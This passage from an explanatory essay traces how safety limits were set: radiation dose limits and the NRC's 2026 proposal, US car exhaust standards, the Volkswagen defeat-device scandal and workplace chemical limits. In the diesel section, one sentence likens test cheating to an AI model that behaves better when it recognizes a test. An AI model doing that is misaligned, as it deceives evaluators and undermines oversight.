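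Some values had weaker support. The ICRP recommended that pregnant workers receive no more than 0.2 rem at the surface of the abdomen for the rest of the pregnancy. The researchers found no clear reason for that figure beyond a general aim of protecting the foetus about as well as a member of the public. The ICRP later advised that the foetus itself should be unlikely to receive more than about 0.1 rem, which matches the public limit. It also set a maximum of 50 rem for emergency workers, except when saving lives, but didn't explain the figure in 1990 or when it repeated it in 1997. The researchers guessed that this limit was meant to prevent acute injury, because the ICRP put the start of serious acute effects at 100 rem in another report.

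The values for volunteers in medical research had the clearest logic. The ICRP sorted studies by risk and required a greater benefit to society from riskier ones. A study with a risk of about one in a million (a dose below 0.01 rem) needed only a minor benefit, such as an increase in knowledge. One with a risk of one in a thousand (a dose above 1 rem) needed a substantial benefit, usually saving lives or preventing serious disease. The boundaries were still powers of ten, chosen for convenience.

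The review probably understates how much thought went into some of the numbers, since committees don't publish everything they discuss. But several of the values it covers had no published derivation, even though they came from the leading international body in a field with unusually good human data.

The ICRP's next full recommendations, in 2007, did not change the dose limits. They did cut the estimated risk of hereditary harm, the concern that had originally led to the 5 rem limit, to about 1 in 100,000 per rem of worker exposure, roughly an eighth of the 1990 figure.

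### Why US law kept 5 rem

The NRC last overhauled its radiation standards in 1991, after working on them through the 1980s, and mostly followed the ICRP's 1977 recommendations. It justified the worker limit by saying the risk of a fatal cancer from work would roughly equal the risk of death in other industries. By then the estimated risk per rem had quadrupled, so the comparison was out of date.

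The NRC knew about the ICRP's new worker limit but declined to adopt it, citing "regulatory experience". Presumably it meant that ALARA already kept most workers well below 2 rem, so lowering the limit would cost money and protect few people. Timing may also have mattered, because the ICRP finished its revision just as the NRC was finishing its rule. The NRC did adopt the ICRP's lower limit for the public, which the ICRP had published earlier, in 1985.

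In 2008 the NRC's staff recommended bringing its rules closer to the ICRP's, and in 2012 they asked to develop a case for a lower worker limit. The commissioners refused, though they allowed work on updating the methods of calculating dose. When the staff asked for public comments in 2014, most responses were unfavourable, largely because commenters doubted that the safety benefits were worth the cost. The NRC ended the project in 2016.

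Three petitions in 2015 asked the NRC to loosen its rules by abandoning LNT, dropping ALARA and raising the worker limit to 10 rem. They relied on hormesis, the idea that low doses of radiation are good for people. The NRC denied the petitions in 2021 because it saw no compelling evidence for hormesis and because no authoritative scientific body supported using it in regulation.

The NRC thus rejected both a cut to 2 rem and a rise to 10. In each case, those who wanted a change had to supply strong evidence, while keeping the existing limit required only a finding that it was still adequate. The NRC has been just as cautious about research on cataracts. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, the successor of the American committee that set the early limits, recommended in 2016 cutting the yearly limit for the lens of the eye from 15 rem to 5. In its 2026 proposal,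 the NRC calls the findings preliminary and adds that 15 rem is less than half of the 50 rad at which the ICRP now thinks cataracts may begin. This isn't very reassuring if damage to the lens accumulates, because a worker who received the limit every year would pass 50 rad in the fourth year.

### The proposal of July 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The order set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity, to 400 gigawatts by 2050. It told the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA, which in the order's words "lack sound scientific basis", and to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead. The NRC took this to mean that a plant which stays below the limits would have little more to do.

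The NRC published its answer on 15 July 2026. It kept LNT because it had found no alternative model that scientists agree on and regulators could use. For the same reason, it rejected a purely determinate limit for cancer, which would require a dose known to be safe. It also cited the conclusion of a 2020 analysis that a threshold for cancer, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem. A limit derived from such a threshold might be less than a fifth of the present limit, which weakens the case for using a threshold to relax the rules.

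ALARA fared worse. According to the NRC, plants could not tell when they had reduced doses enough, and inspectors could enforce the principle unevenly. Operators often treated every available reduction as compulsory and generally spent far more per person-rem than the NRC's own figure. The NRC's complaint is about how people apply ALARA, since it still stands by its 2021 explanation that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It considered clarifying the principle but decided that this would not solve the problem permanently.

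The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which certain doses trigger certain duties. Zhang gives two examples from the existing rules. Above 0.1 rem a year, an operator must train the worker, and above 0.5 rem it must monitor the worker's dose individually. Below 5 rem, an operator could also argue that further protection costs too much, using the $5,200 figure as a guide.

"Our radiation dose limits remain unchanged," NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the press release *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026). The proposal keeps the main limits but adds exceptions. Workers could exceed certain annual limits if they took specified precautions and stayed within a multi-year total, and operators could apply case by case for higher dose limits for the public.

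The same press release describes the limits as well below the levels linked to known health effects. That is a fair description of a single year at 5 rem. But a worker who received the limit every year would reach 10 rem in two years, about the dose below which the effect on cancer among the bomb survivors is hard to detect, and could go far beyond it over a career. The NRC cannot easily keep LNT and also present the limit as a safe dose.

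The Union of Concerned Scientists sees no technical or practical reason to change how LNT or ALARA is used, and says that the wishes of the White House and industry should not drive regulatory science. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former Environmental Protection Agency staff, wants the NRC to redo or abandon the changes and disputes the claim that they will help the nuclear industry grow (*EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, 2026). The NRC's own figures give that last objection some support. It expects the changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is very little when one large reactor costs billions, though it says there are also benefits it couldn't quantify.

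Critics also worry that doses could rise. Pappas (2026) writes in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear facilities could receive more radiation than they do now. McDermott (2026) asked the NRC about rising doses for *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, and the agency pointed to its remaining standards and to industry practice. Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors and says the clearer rules will mainly help companies design and build smaller ones faster.

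The NRC missed the executive order's 23 November deadline for a final rule and had still not issued one by early December 2026. In March, officials had said they would meet the deadline (*NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, Nuclear News, 2026), but the proposed rule then came out two and a half months late. By 1 September, the planned date for the final rule was 17 February 2027 (*Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, has already dropped ALARA without a public rulemaking.

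### A limit without ALARA

The NRC is on course to keep LNT and the 5 rem limit but drop ALARA, the general duty to reduce doses, even though ALARA follows more directly from LNT than the limit does. If every dose carries some risk, it makes sense to reduce doses wherever that is cheap, but LNT gives no particular reason to set the limit at 5 rem.

One explanation for the survival of the 5 rem limit is that a number is easier to defend than a judgement. An inspector can compare a worker's recorded dose with 5 rem, but two inspectors may disagree about whether a dose is "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Cost probably matters more. If most workers' doses are far below 5 rem, the limit rarely forces an operator to do anything, so operators have little reason to campaign against it. ALARA, by contrast, can apply to every shield and every maintenance job. On this view, the limit's survival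 is weak evidence that 5 rem is the right number, because for decades ALARA did much to keep doses low.

It also means that the limit will matter more if the NRC drops ALARA. The safe-industry argument assumed an average dose below 1 rem, and at the 1990 risk estimate it depends on an average below 0.25 rem. The limit alone does not guarantee either average. Existing plants may well keep doses low, since they already have the equipment and habits, and the NRC says their current programmes would comply with the new rule. New reactors are a better test of whether doses stay low without ALARA, because their designers will have no general duty to go below the limit when they decide how much shielding to install.

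## Car exhaust limits since 1970

The radiation committees mostly chose limits that hospitals and power plants could already meet. In 1970, by contrast, the US Congress ordered car manufacturers to cut exhaust pollutants by 90 percent within five or six years, although nobody knew how to mass-produce a car that clean.

The law covered carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. Carbon monoxide reduces the blood's ability to carry oxygen. Hydrocarbons are mostly unburnt fuel, and in sunlight they react with nitrogen oxides to form the ozone in smog. By the 1975 model year, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide had to fall 90 percent below the levels allowed in 1970. Nitrogen oxides had no federal limit yet, so Congress measured their 90 percent cut, due by the 1976 model year, from the average for uncontrolled 1971 cars. The new limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon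 monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides.

### Ninety percent of what?

Earlier federal limits had been much easier for carmakers to meet. Officials had to consider cost and feasibility, and in 1966 they extended the limits that carmakers were already meeting in California to the whole country. In *Regulating the Automobile*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Heywood, Jacoby and colleagues (1977) attribute the change in 1970 to the rise of the environmental movement and to impatience with the industry. The Justice Department had also accused the carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and settled the case in 1969.

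At a White House meeting that year, the carmakers agreed to reduce emissions significantly by 1980 so that the air could meet health standards by 1990. Officials at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) calculated that, compared with uncontrolled cars, carbon monoxide had to fall by 92.5 percent, nitrogen oxides by 93.6 percent and hydrocarbons by 99 percent. Senator Thomas Eagleton later recalled these figures at a hearing, published in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* (1972). He added that Congress had decided the country could not wait until 1990.

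The figures probably came from a paper that Delbert Barth and colleagues presented in June 1970. According to Heywood and colleagues, it was virtually the only analysis at the time that linked car emissions to air quality. Congress adopted its general conclusion that emissions had to fall by more than 90 percent, but not its individual results. Heywood and colleagues consider the use of the same round number for all three pollutants good evidence that Congress put symbolism ahead of science.

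The table supports them. The levels for uncontrolled cars come from the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973).

| Pollutant | Uncontrolled cars (grams per mile) | Limit in the 1970 law | Cut from uncontrolled cars | Cut HEW thought necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 | 95% | 99% |
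| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 96% | 92.5% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 | 89% | 93.6% |

The law was therefore stricter than HEW's analysis on carbon monoxide and looser on the other two. (The comparison is rough, because the test had changed in the meantime.)

Carmakers objected mainly to the deadline. General Motors' president, Edward Cole, wrote to Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's main author, that meeting the limits by 1975 "simply is not technologically possible". In the letter, which appears in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970), Cole distinguished laboratory cars, some of which already had very low emissions, from the millions of production cars that had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. He asked Congress to let officials decide what was needed to protect health and whether the technology existed.

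The senators knew they were taking a risk. "I don't suppose anyone knows exactly whether they can make it or not," said John Sherman Cooper, the senior Republican on the committee, in a newspaper article that Muskie placed in the Congressional Record (1970). Cooper thought that companies would make their greatest effort only if the law set a fixed standard, and that Congress could always relax it later. The Senate passed the bill 73 to 0.

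### The rollback formula

Barth calculated the cuts with a method called rollback, which assumes that the concentration of a pollutant in the air, above the natural background, is proportional to the amount people emit.

Let F be the worst reading to expect in a future year without new controls, D the desired reading and B the background. Emissions can then remain at a fraction (D − B)/(F − B) of their uncontrolled level, and the required cut is the rest:

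R = (F − D) / (F − B).

To get F, the analyst multiplies the worst recent reading by a factor for growth in traffic.

Carbon monoxide makes a simple example. In 1971 the government's new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set an air quality standard of 9 parts per million over eight hours. Suppose that the worst recent reading is 54, that traffic growth will double emissions by 1990, and that the background is 1. F is then 108, and

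R = (108 − 9) / (108 − 1) = 92.5 percent.

These inputs are illustrative, but they reproduce HEW's figure. The required cut depends heavily on the forecast. If emissions would grow by only 50 percent, the required cut is 90 percent, which lets each car emit a third more than a 92.5 percent cut does. If instead 18 parts per million is safe, the required cut is 84 percent, and each car can emit more than twice as much.

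The formula also treats the worst reading as a fixed property of a city, although that reading depends heavily on the weather and on where officials put the monitor. Heywood and colleagues compare using peak readings to judging a year's air by one hour picked at random. The formula applies the same percentage to every source of a pollutant and assumes that cars will perform on the road as they do in the test.

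It is reasonable to assume that carbon monoxide levels fall in proportion to emissions, because the gas changes little between the exhaust pipe and the monitor. The assumption is much weaker for smog, because ozone forms through chemical reactions and may not fall in proportion to hydrocarbons. Analysts have continued to use rollback, which relies on this assumption, for ozone because it is quick and simple. Napelenok (2013), in *A direct sensitivity approach to predict hourly ozone*, warns that rollback may not represent how the air changes when emissions fall.

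The air measurements were part of the trouble. The EPA had found that its standard method for measuring nitrogen oxides in the air could greatly overstate their concentrations. By June 1973 the agency's first head, William Ruckelshaus, had questioned both the method and the related car limit, according to the Congressional Record's *The 1970 Clean Air Act* (1973), but the limit of 0.4 grams stayed in the law.

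Heywood and colleagues concluded that the limits came from a model with "almost no empirical basis whatever", and nobody could tell from the available data whether the limits were anywhere near correct. This is a criticism of the calibration and doesn't mean the limits were too strict. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the health evidence behind the air quality standards and found the data unsatisfactory, but saw no substantial reason to change the standards.

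Better data would have taken years to collect. At Kenmore Square in Boston, carbon monoxide averaged about 6 parts per million in 1974, and a typical day differed from that average by 1.6. Cleaner cars should have lowered the average by about 0.5 parts per million a year. One year of daily readings would have been enough to show that the air was improving, but measuring the rate of improvement to within about 20 percent would have taken more than three years.

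### The deadlines slip

The law gave the EPA very little discretion. It could suspend the 1975 limits for only one year, and a company that wanted a suspension had to show that effective technology was not available. The EPA also had to find that the company had made every good-faith effort to meet the limits, that a suspension was essential to the public interest or public health, and that the National Academy of Sciences had not found suitable technology.

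Volvo applied in March 1972, and Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester soon followed. Ruckelshaus refused all five in May. The four American companies went to court, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court sent their applications back to him in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*.

The court compared the two mistakes the EPA could make. If it wrongly granted a suspension, the air would be somewhat dirtier for a time. If it wrongly refused one, carmakers might be unable to build enough cars, with grave consequences for jobs and the economy. The court considered a wrong refusal the greater risk. It therefore required the EPA to be highly confident that carmakers could meet the limits, and to support any prediction about technology with a detailed and reliable method. Congress had put the burden of proof on the carmakers, and the court moved much of it back to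 the EPA.

On 11 April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the suspension but set interim limits. For most of the country, the limits were 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 of carbon monoxide, which he thought most models could meet without a catalytic converter, a device that cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine. California's limits were 0.9 and 9.0, which he expected to require a converter on every new passenger car. About a tenth of American car sales were in California, so companies would learn to mass-produce converters before they needed them everywhere. He was mainly worried about faulty assembly and shortages of parts if the whole industry switched to converters in a single year.

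Less than two months later, Ruckelshaus's acting successor, Robert Fri, wrote to Muskie that meeting the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits was now clearly feasible. The suspension had already taken effect. The EPA also delayed the nitrogen oxide limit by a year, and Congress added another year to all three in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo.

Clean air now had to be weighed against fuel economy. Constance Holden reported in a *Science* article, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975), that the carmakers wanted to freeze the limits for five years. President Ford offered to freeze the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits at the stricter levels then in force in California if the carmakers pledged to improve fuel economy by 40 percent. A member of Muskie's staff thought this was a bad bargain because much of that improvement had already happened.

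Catalytic converters had also raised a new concern, because they turned sulphur in petrol into sulphuric acid. In a message to Congress (Ford Library Museum, 1975), Ford cited possible health hazards from control devices as a reason to review the limits. An EPA researcher told Holden that the danger was beginning to look overblown, but the EPA delayed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits again that year.

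By July 1977 carmakers were preparing 1978 models that they could not legally sell, so Congress had to act. One disputed proposal would have allowed 9 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. According to figures in the Congressional Record, it would have left twelve urban areas above the health standard in 2000, compared with five under the committee's bill. Defenders of the industry said that hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide had each fallen by 83 percent since 1970, a figure also in the Congressional Record. The EPA's numbers suggest that this was the reduction from uncontrolled cars. The law, however, measured its 90 percent cut from the 1970 limits. Compared with those, the interim limits were 63 percent lower for hydrocarbons and 56 percent lower for carbon monoxide.

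The amendments of August 1977 finally settled the dates.

| Limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | Due before the 1977 amendments | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons, 0.41 | 1975 | 1978 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide, 3.4 | 1975 | 1978 | 1981, with waivers for some models until 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 0.4 | 1976 | 1978 | 1994 to 1996, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) notes that Congress deferred the deadlines for cars, while states that missed their air quality deadlines faced stiff sanctions. New York City's environmental chief had already complained of a "double standard" in 1975, because cities needed cleaner cars to meet their own deadlines.

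### Technology-forcing

Lawyers call a standard technology-forcing if companies cannot meet it with the technology they have when lawmakers adopt it. Muskie justified such standards by arguing that Congress should first establish what health requires, even if this means asking industries "to do what seems to be impossible at the present time" (quoted in Moore, *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*).

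The catalytic converter is the usual evidence that setting limits beyond existing technology works. The simplest type uses a metal such as platinum to help hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide burn to water and carbon dioxide. In 1972 General Motors told the Senate that it had tested over 600 catalysts from 42 suppliers. None had met the standards for 50,000 miles, and some promising ones had lasted less than 5,000. As late as 1973, GM considered converters on its 1975 models out of the question. By March 1975, 85 percent of its cars had them. The converters also saved fuel, because engineers could tune the engine for efficiency and let the converter clean the exhaust.

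The law clearly increased companies' efforts to control emissions. General Motors' spending on emission control rose from $120 million in 1970 to a planned $225 million in 1972, and it had over 3,600 people working on the problem at least part-time. Heywood and colleagues compared this with car safety, where the regulator had to prove that a new requirement was practicable before imposing it, and very few major requirements followed. The exhaust limits reversed the burden of proof, which gave companies more reason to spend money on research and less to spend it on arguing.

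Another partly accidental benefit was the removal of lead from petrol. Lead damages children's brains. It also ruins catalysts, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol. Former officials interviewed for the EPA Alumni Association's *Early Implementation of the Clean Air Act of 1970 in California* regard the removal of lead as one of the law's important effects.

There is also a good case against technology-forcing. Heywood and colleagues judged in 1977 that it had not worked, because new cars still emitted far more than the limits Congress had set for 1976 allowed. They were too pessimistic in doubting that anyone would ever meet those limits, since the hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980, but two of their other criticisms were better founded.

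One was that a short deadline encourages companies to improve what they already have. Congress had hoped for radically new engines, and carmakers added converters to the old one. A study by Columbia, Harvard and MIT recommended delaying the final limits for this reason, so that companies would not commit all their resources to catalysts. (Honda, however, had developed a new type of engine that it said could already meet the limits, at least in small cars.)

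The other criticism was that the test used carefully tuned and maintained prototypes. A car stood for 12 hours in a mild room, then staff pushed it onto rollers and a trained driver took it through simulated Los Angeles traffic. EPA surveys found much higher emissions from cars in ordinary use. In 1975, a sample of 587 cars of that model year averaged 22.9 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, when the limit was 15. Manufacturers normally aimed for about half the limit on a new car, so emissions may have tripled in less than a year on the road. Heywood and colleagues thought that more durable controls might reduce pollution more than a lower limit for prototypes would.

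The threat was also never fully credible. The companies, the court and Congress all understood that the EPA could not realistically stop Detroit from selling cars. Cooper had said from the start that Congress could relax the law. In practice, the companies had to meet a series of interim limits, each strict enough to require some work and loose enough to keep factories open. The 90 percent figure probably still mattered, because every delay expired and a company that wanted another had to show some progress.

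The nitrogen oxide limit is the hardest to judge. The United States took about twenty years to reach it, but Japan adopted nearly the same limit (0.25 grams per kilometre) for its 1978 cars, and Japanese companies met it. This suggests that a determined industry could have met the American limit of 0.4 grams per mile much earlier than 1994, though it does not prove that Detroit could have, because Japanese cars were smaller and the test was different. By 1981 most American cars had a three-way converter, which removes all three pollutants at once if a sensor keeps the mixture close to 14.7 parts of air to 1 of fuel.

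Moore, who had been a lawyer for the Senate committee, thought that Congress abandoned technology-forcing in 1990. That year's law adopted limits that California already had, which would be halved after 2003 only if the EPA found this necessary, feasible and cost-effective. He was right about the method but too pessimistic about the result, because in 1999 the EPA went well beyond halving and set an average of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, phased in from 2004. Volkswagen's diesel cars could not meet that limit on the road, and the company resorted to fraud.

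### Diesel cars on the road

European governments had encouraged diesel cars, which use less fuel, and by the early 2010s about half of new cars in western Europe were diesels. A diesel engine runs with excess air, which prevents a three-way converter from removing nitrogen oxides. Manufacturers had to use other methods, such as feeding some exhaust back into the engine or injecting a urea solution into the exhaust. These can increase fuel use or engine wear, or require the driver to refill a tank.

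The legal limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars fell from 0.50 grams per kilometre in 2000 to 0.25 in 2005, 0.18 in 2009 under the Euro 5 standard and 0.08 in 2014 under Euro 6. The test for compliance was a 20-minute laboratory run of 11 kilometres, with gentle acceleration and an average speed of 34 kilometres an hour.

Portable equipment then let researchers measure emissions on ordinary roads. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared road measurements from 15 modern diesel cars. On average they emitted about seven times the Euro 6 limit. The group estimated that emissions on the road had fallen by about 40 percent since 2000, while the limit had fallen by about 85 percent.

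The International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in the United States, expecting better results under the stricter American rules. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, showing that a diesel could meet it. California's regulators and the EPA pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

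Volkswagen was unusual in how it cheated, but other companies' cars also had high emissions on the road. Those companies designed their emissions controls to work well under test conditions and much less well outside them. European law banned "defeat devices" but made an exception for software that protects the engine from damage, and manufacturers interpreted the exception broadly. Some Volkswagen cars reduced their emissions controls whenever the outside temperature was below 15°C or above 33°C. The test took place between 20 and 30°C, and much of Europe is colder than 15°C for most of the year. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exception cannot cover software that operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions.

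In each case the company improved the reading without improving what the reading was supposed to represent. Banks can do the same by lowering the risk weights behind a capital ratio, and so does an AI model if it behaves better when it recognizes a test.

### Conformity factors

The European Commission was already working on a road test before the scandal. A road test is harder to game than a laboratory test, but no two trips are alike and portable equipment is less accurate than laboratory equipment. The new test could also have made most of the diesel cars then on sale illegal. In October 2015, less than six weeks after the Volkswagen affair became public, national governments agreed to multiply the legal limit in the road test by numbers called "conformity factors".

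| Applies to new models from | Conformity factor | Nitrogen oxides allowed on the road (milligrams per kilometre) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.5, soon lowered to 1.43 | 120, then 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The earlier of the two original factors, 2.1, mainly gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. The extra 0.5 in the later one allowed for measurement error, as did the much smaller margin in Italy's draft drink-driving rules. The Commission had wanted lower factors, but governments, some with large car industries, negotiated higher ones.

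Compared with the law, this was a concession, since 168 milligrams was more than double the stated limit and barely below the 180 that Euro 5 had allowed in the laboratory since 2009. But the cars measured in 2014 had emitted well over 500 on the road, so a car that met even the looser factor was a large improvement. The European Parliament nearly blocked the rule in February 2016, when a motion to reject it failed by 317 votes to 323.

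Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which had serious air pollution from diesel traffic, challenged the factors in court, and in December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled for them. The Commission had adopted the factors under its power to fill in technical details, but the court held that a multiplier in the test procedure amounted to a new limit. The Commission had no authority to change the limit of 80 milligrams, which the Parliament and the national governments had set in legislation.

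Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and the factors stayed in force. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment because the rule did not directly affect the cities in the legal sense, so they had no right to sue. It did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. By then the 2.1 factor had expired for new cars, and diesels that had passed the road test were generally much cleaner than their predecessors. The change of test seems to have done more to reduce nitrogen oxides on European roads than the previous cut in the limit from 180 to 80.

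### Euro 7 and the limits in 2026

In November 2022 the Commission proposed a new standard, Euro 7, which would have lowered the diesel limit from 80 to 60 milligrams, the same as for petrol cars, and widened the range of driving conditions in the road test. Carmakers said it would cost too much and take money from electric cars. Eight governments, including those of France and Italy, opposed any new exhaust limits for cars. The final law of 2024 kept the Euro 6 limits of 60 for petrol and 80 for diesel. Its new requirements mostly concerned other things, such as brake dust and the durability of electric car batteries. The law applies to new models from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later.

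American limits are now much lower than those in the 1970 law, which General Motors called impossible. That law would have allowed 0.81 grams per mile of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides combined. For the 2025 and 2026 model years, a manufacturer's new cars may emit an average of 0.03. A diesel car at the European limit emits about 0.13 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides alone, though this comparison is less exact because the tests differ.

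Euro 7 requires cars to keep meeting the exhaust limits for 160,000 kilometres or eight years, and slightly looser limits up to 200,000 kilometres or ten years. The American law of 1970 required cars to meet its limits for 50,000 miles, or about 80,000 kilometres.

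## Studies of many limits at once, 1980 to 2001

Radiation and car exhaust are only two cases and may not be typical. In the late 1980s several researchers looked for patterns in how American regulators choose numbers, mostly by examining dozens or hundreds of limits and decisions together. Two of these studies were about limits on chemicals in workplace air, which many countries had copied from a single American list.

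### Threshold limit values

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a voluntary body with no formal ties to the government, despite its name. Since the 1940s it has published threshold limit values (TLVs) for chemicals in workplace air. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines a TLV as a concentration that "nearly all workers" should be able to breathe every working day of their careers without harm to their health.

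ACGIH intended TLVs as guidelines, but governments made them law. In the early 1970s the new US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted almost the entire 1968 list as binding limits. West Germany, Britain, Japan and Sweden built their own lists on the TLVs. *The Role of Threshold Limit Values in U.S. Air Pollution Policy* (Robinson and Paxman, 1992) describes how American officials even used them for outdoor air.

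ACGIH also publishes a short explanation of each TLV. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, read the 1986 edition, which covered nearly 600 chemicals. They found 104 for which unpublished information from companies seemed to have been important, including 15 for which it was the only basis for the TLV. New Jersey's health department asked 17 companies for the original documents. Nine sent material or comments, but the department never obtained most of the documents. For zinc stearate, ACGIH had cited many years of experience in the rubber industry without ill effects. The company that made this claim had thrown away its letter and said that nobody had done an organized study of the workers.

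From 1970 ACGIH's TLV committee also used company employees as consultants, and often put them in charge of their own employers' products. A Dow toxicologist, for example, was responsible for vinyl chloride, which Dow made. Hervey Elkins, a long-serving member of the committee, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended TLVs far above the levels at which their own companies took action in their plants.

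Castleman and Ziem had no fixed rule for deciding when company information was important, and they acknowledged that other experts would produce a slightly different list. They didn't compare the 104 TLVs with the other TLVs. Their count therefore shows that the committee relied on evidence nobody else could check, but not that its numbers were too high as a result. The committee had few alternatives, because before 1971 no federal agency regulated hazards in general industry and government scientists had little access to factories. The committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, wanted more company data and in 1969 called the chemical industry's contribution "pathetic".

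### Health effects or achievable exposures?

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested whether TLVs protect nearly all workers. They took the human studies that ACGIH had cited and kept those that reported both the exposure and how many people it had affected. If TLVs were this protective, few people exposed at or below them should have been affected.

| | 1976 list | 1986 list |
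|---|---|---|
| Chemicals with usable data | 70 | 29 |
| Groups of people studied | 158 | 72 |
| Share affected at or below the TLV | 17% | 14% |
| Correlation (r²) between exposure relative to the TLV and share affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| Correlation (r²) between the TLV and the exposures in the cited studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The TLVs matched the exposures in the cited studies much better than they matched the harm, and were typically within a factor of two of the average exposure. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had mostly chosen levels it thought industry could achieve.

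The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Factories have good reason to keep the most poisonous chemicals at the lowest concentrations, so TLVs would track exposures to some extent even if the committee cared only about health. For the 1986 list, Roach and Rappaport also restricted their search to studies that seemed to include exposures at or below the TLV, which probably tightened the match. The 17 percent figure is also rough. Many groups had about ten people, the effects ranged from a sore throat to lung disease, and some of those affected might have had the same symptoms anyway. But one large study pulls the average down. It covered 1,182 workers exposed to the explosive tetryl, only 4 percent of whom were affected, and without it the figure is 27 percent.

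Their reading of the original papers is more convincing. For 28 chemicals, they compared ACGIH's stated reason for the 1976 TLV with what the cited researchers had found in people exposed to lower levels. In 21 cases, the researchers had already reported ill effects below the TLV. For example, ACGIH recommended a limit of 0.1 parts per million for chlorine dioxide to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but a study it relied on had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers exposed to less than that. Only five of the 28 TLVs were consistent with the cited research, and ACGIH later lowered three of those.

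Ernest Mastromatteo, the committee's chairman in 1988, replied that TLVs were based on health and that "nearly all" had never meant everyone. ACGIH's booklet warned that a small percentage of workers might feel discomfort at the TLV and that a smaller percentage might become ill. Stokinger said that in more than 40 years no serious health effects had occurred where exposures stayed at or below the TLVs. But his claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the limit for benzene had fallen from 100 parts per million to 10, and the limit for vinyl chloride from 500 to 5, as researchers learned that both cause cancer.

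In 1968 Stokinger came close to conceding the point with another argument, that a decade or two of industrial experience gave "realistic" TLVs without the large safety factors that lead to "wasteful over-engineering". He was right to count the cost of safety factors. But he was taking the absence of obvious illness at existing exposures as evidence that they were safe, just as Mutscheller had done with X-ray staff in 1924. The TLVs may still have done much good, because a limit can improve the worst workplaces even if it only requires them to match the average. Galer (1992) lists exposure limits among the measures that people credit with a substantial fall in occupational illness.

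By 1993 Rappaport himself was crediting ACGIH with reforms. Castleman and Ziem rejected that view in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists: Low Threshold of Credibility* (1994), as the subtitle suggests.

### Implied cut-offs in 132 decisions

Government agencies rarely announced how much cancer risk they would accept. Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, tried to infer it from 132 federal decisions on whether to regulate a carcinogen. For each decision, they collected the estimates the agency had made before it acted of the lifetime risk to the most exposed person and the number of cancers in the exposed population. They plotted one estimate against the other and marked which risks the agencies had acted to reduce.

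| Who was at risk | Lifetime risk above which agencies always acted | Lifetime risk below which they never acted |
|---|---|---|
| A small group | 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The whole US population | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Agencies regulated the highest risks whatever the cost. Between the two cut-offs, they regulated only when this cost less than about $2 million per life saved. Evidence of harm therefore decided only the extreme cases. The range between the cut-offs was wide, with the upper one 40 times the lower for small groups and 300 times the lower for the whole country.

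The authors were surprised by how consistent the agencies were, but three things weaken this finding a little. The authors drew the lines after seeing the data and did not test them on new decisions. The cost rule came from only 23 chemicals. The agencies had also calculated the risks themselves, sometimes perhaps with a decision already in mind. Congress's auditors examined three cases in detail and found the risk assessments generally adequate but the basis for the final decisions unclear (GAO 1987).

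The lower cut-off had also moved. Before 1980, officials generally agreed that they could ignore a risk of one in a million or less, however many people it affected. The decisions that raised the cut-off to one in 10,000 for small groups all came after 1983, and Travis and colleagues described their main chart as essentially an analysis of the Reagan administration. Its agencies may simply have been more willing to leave small groups at risk.

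### One in a million

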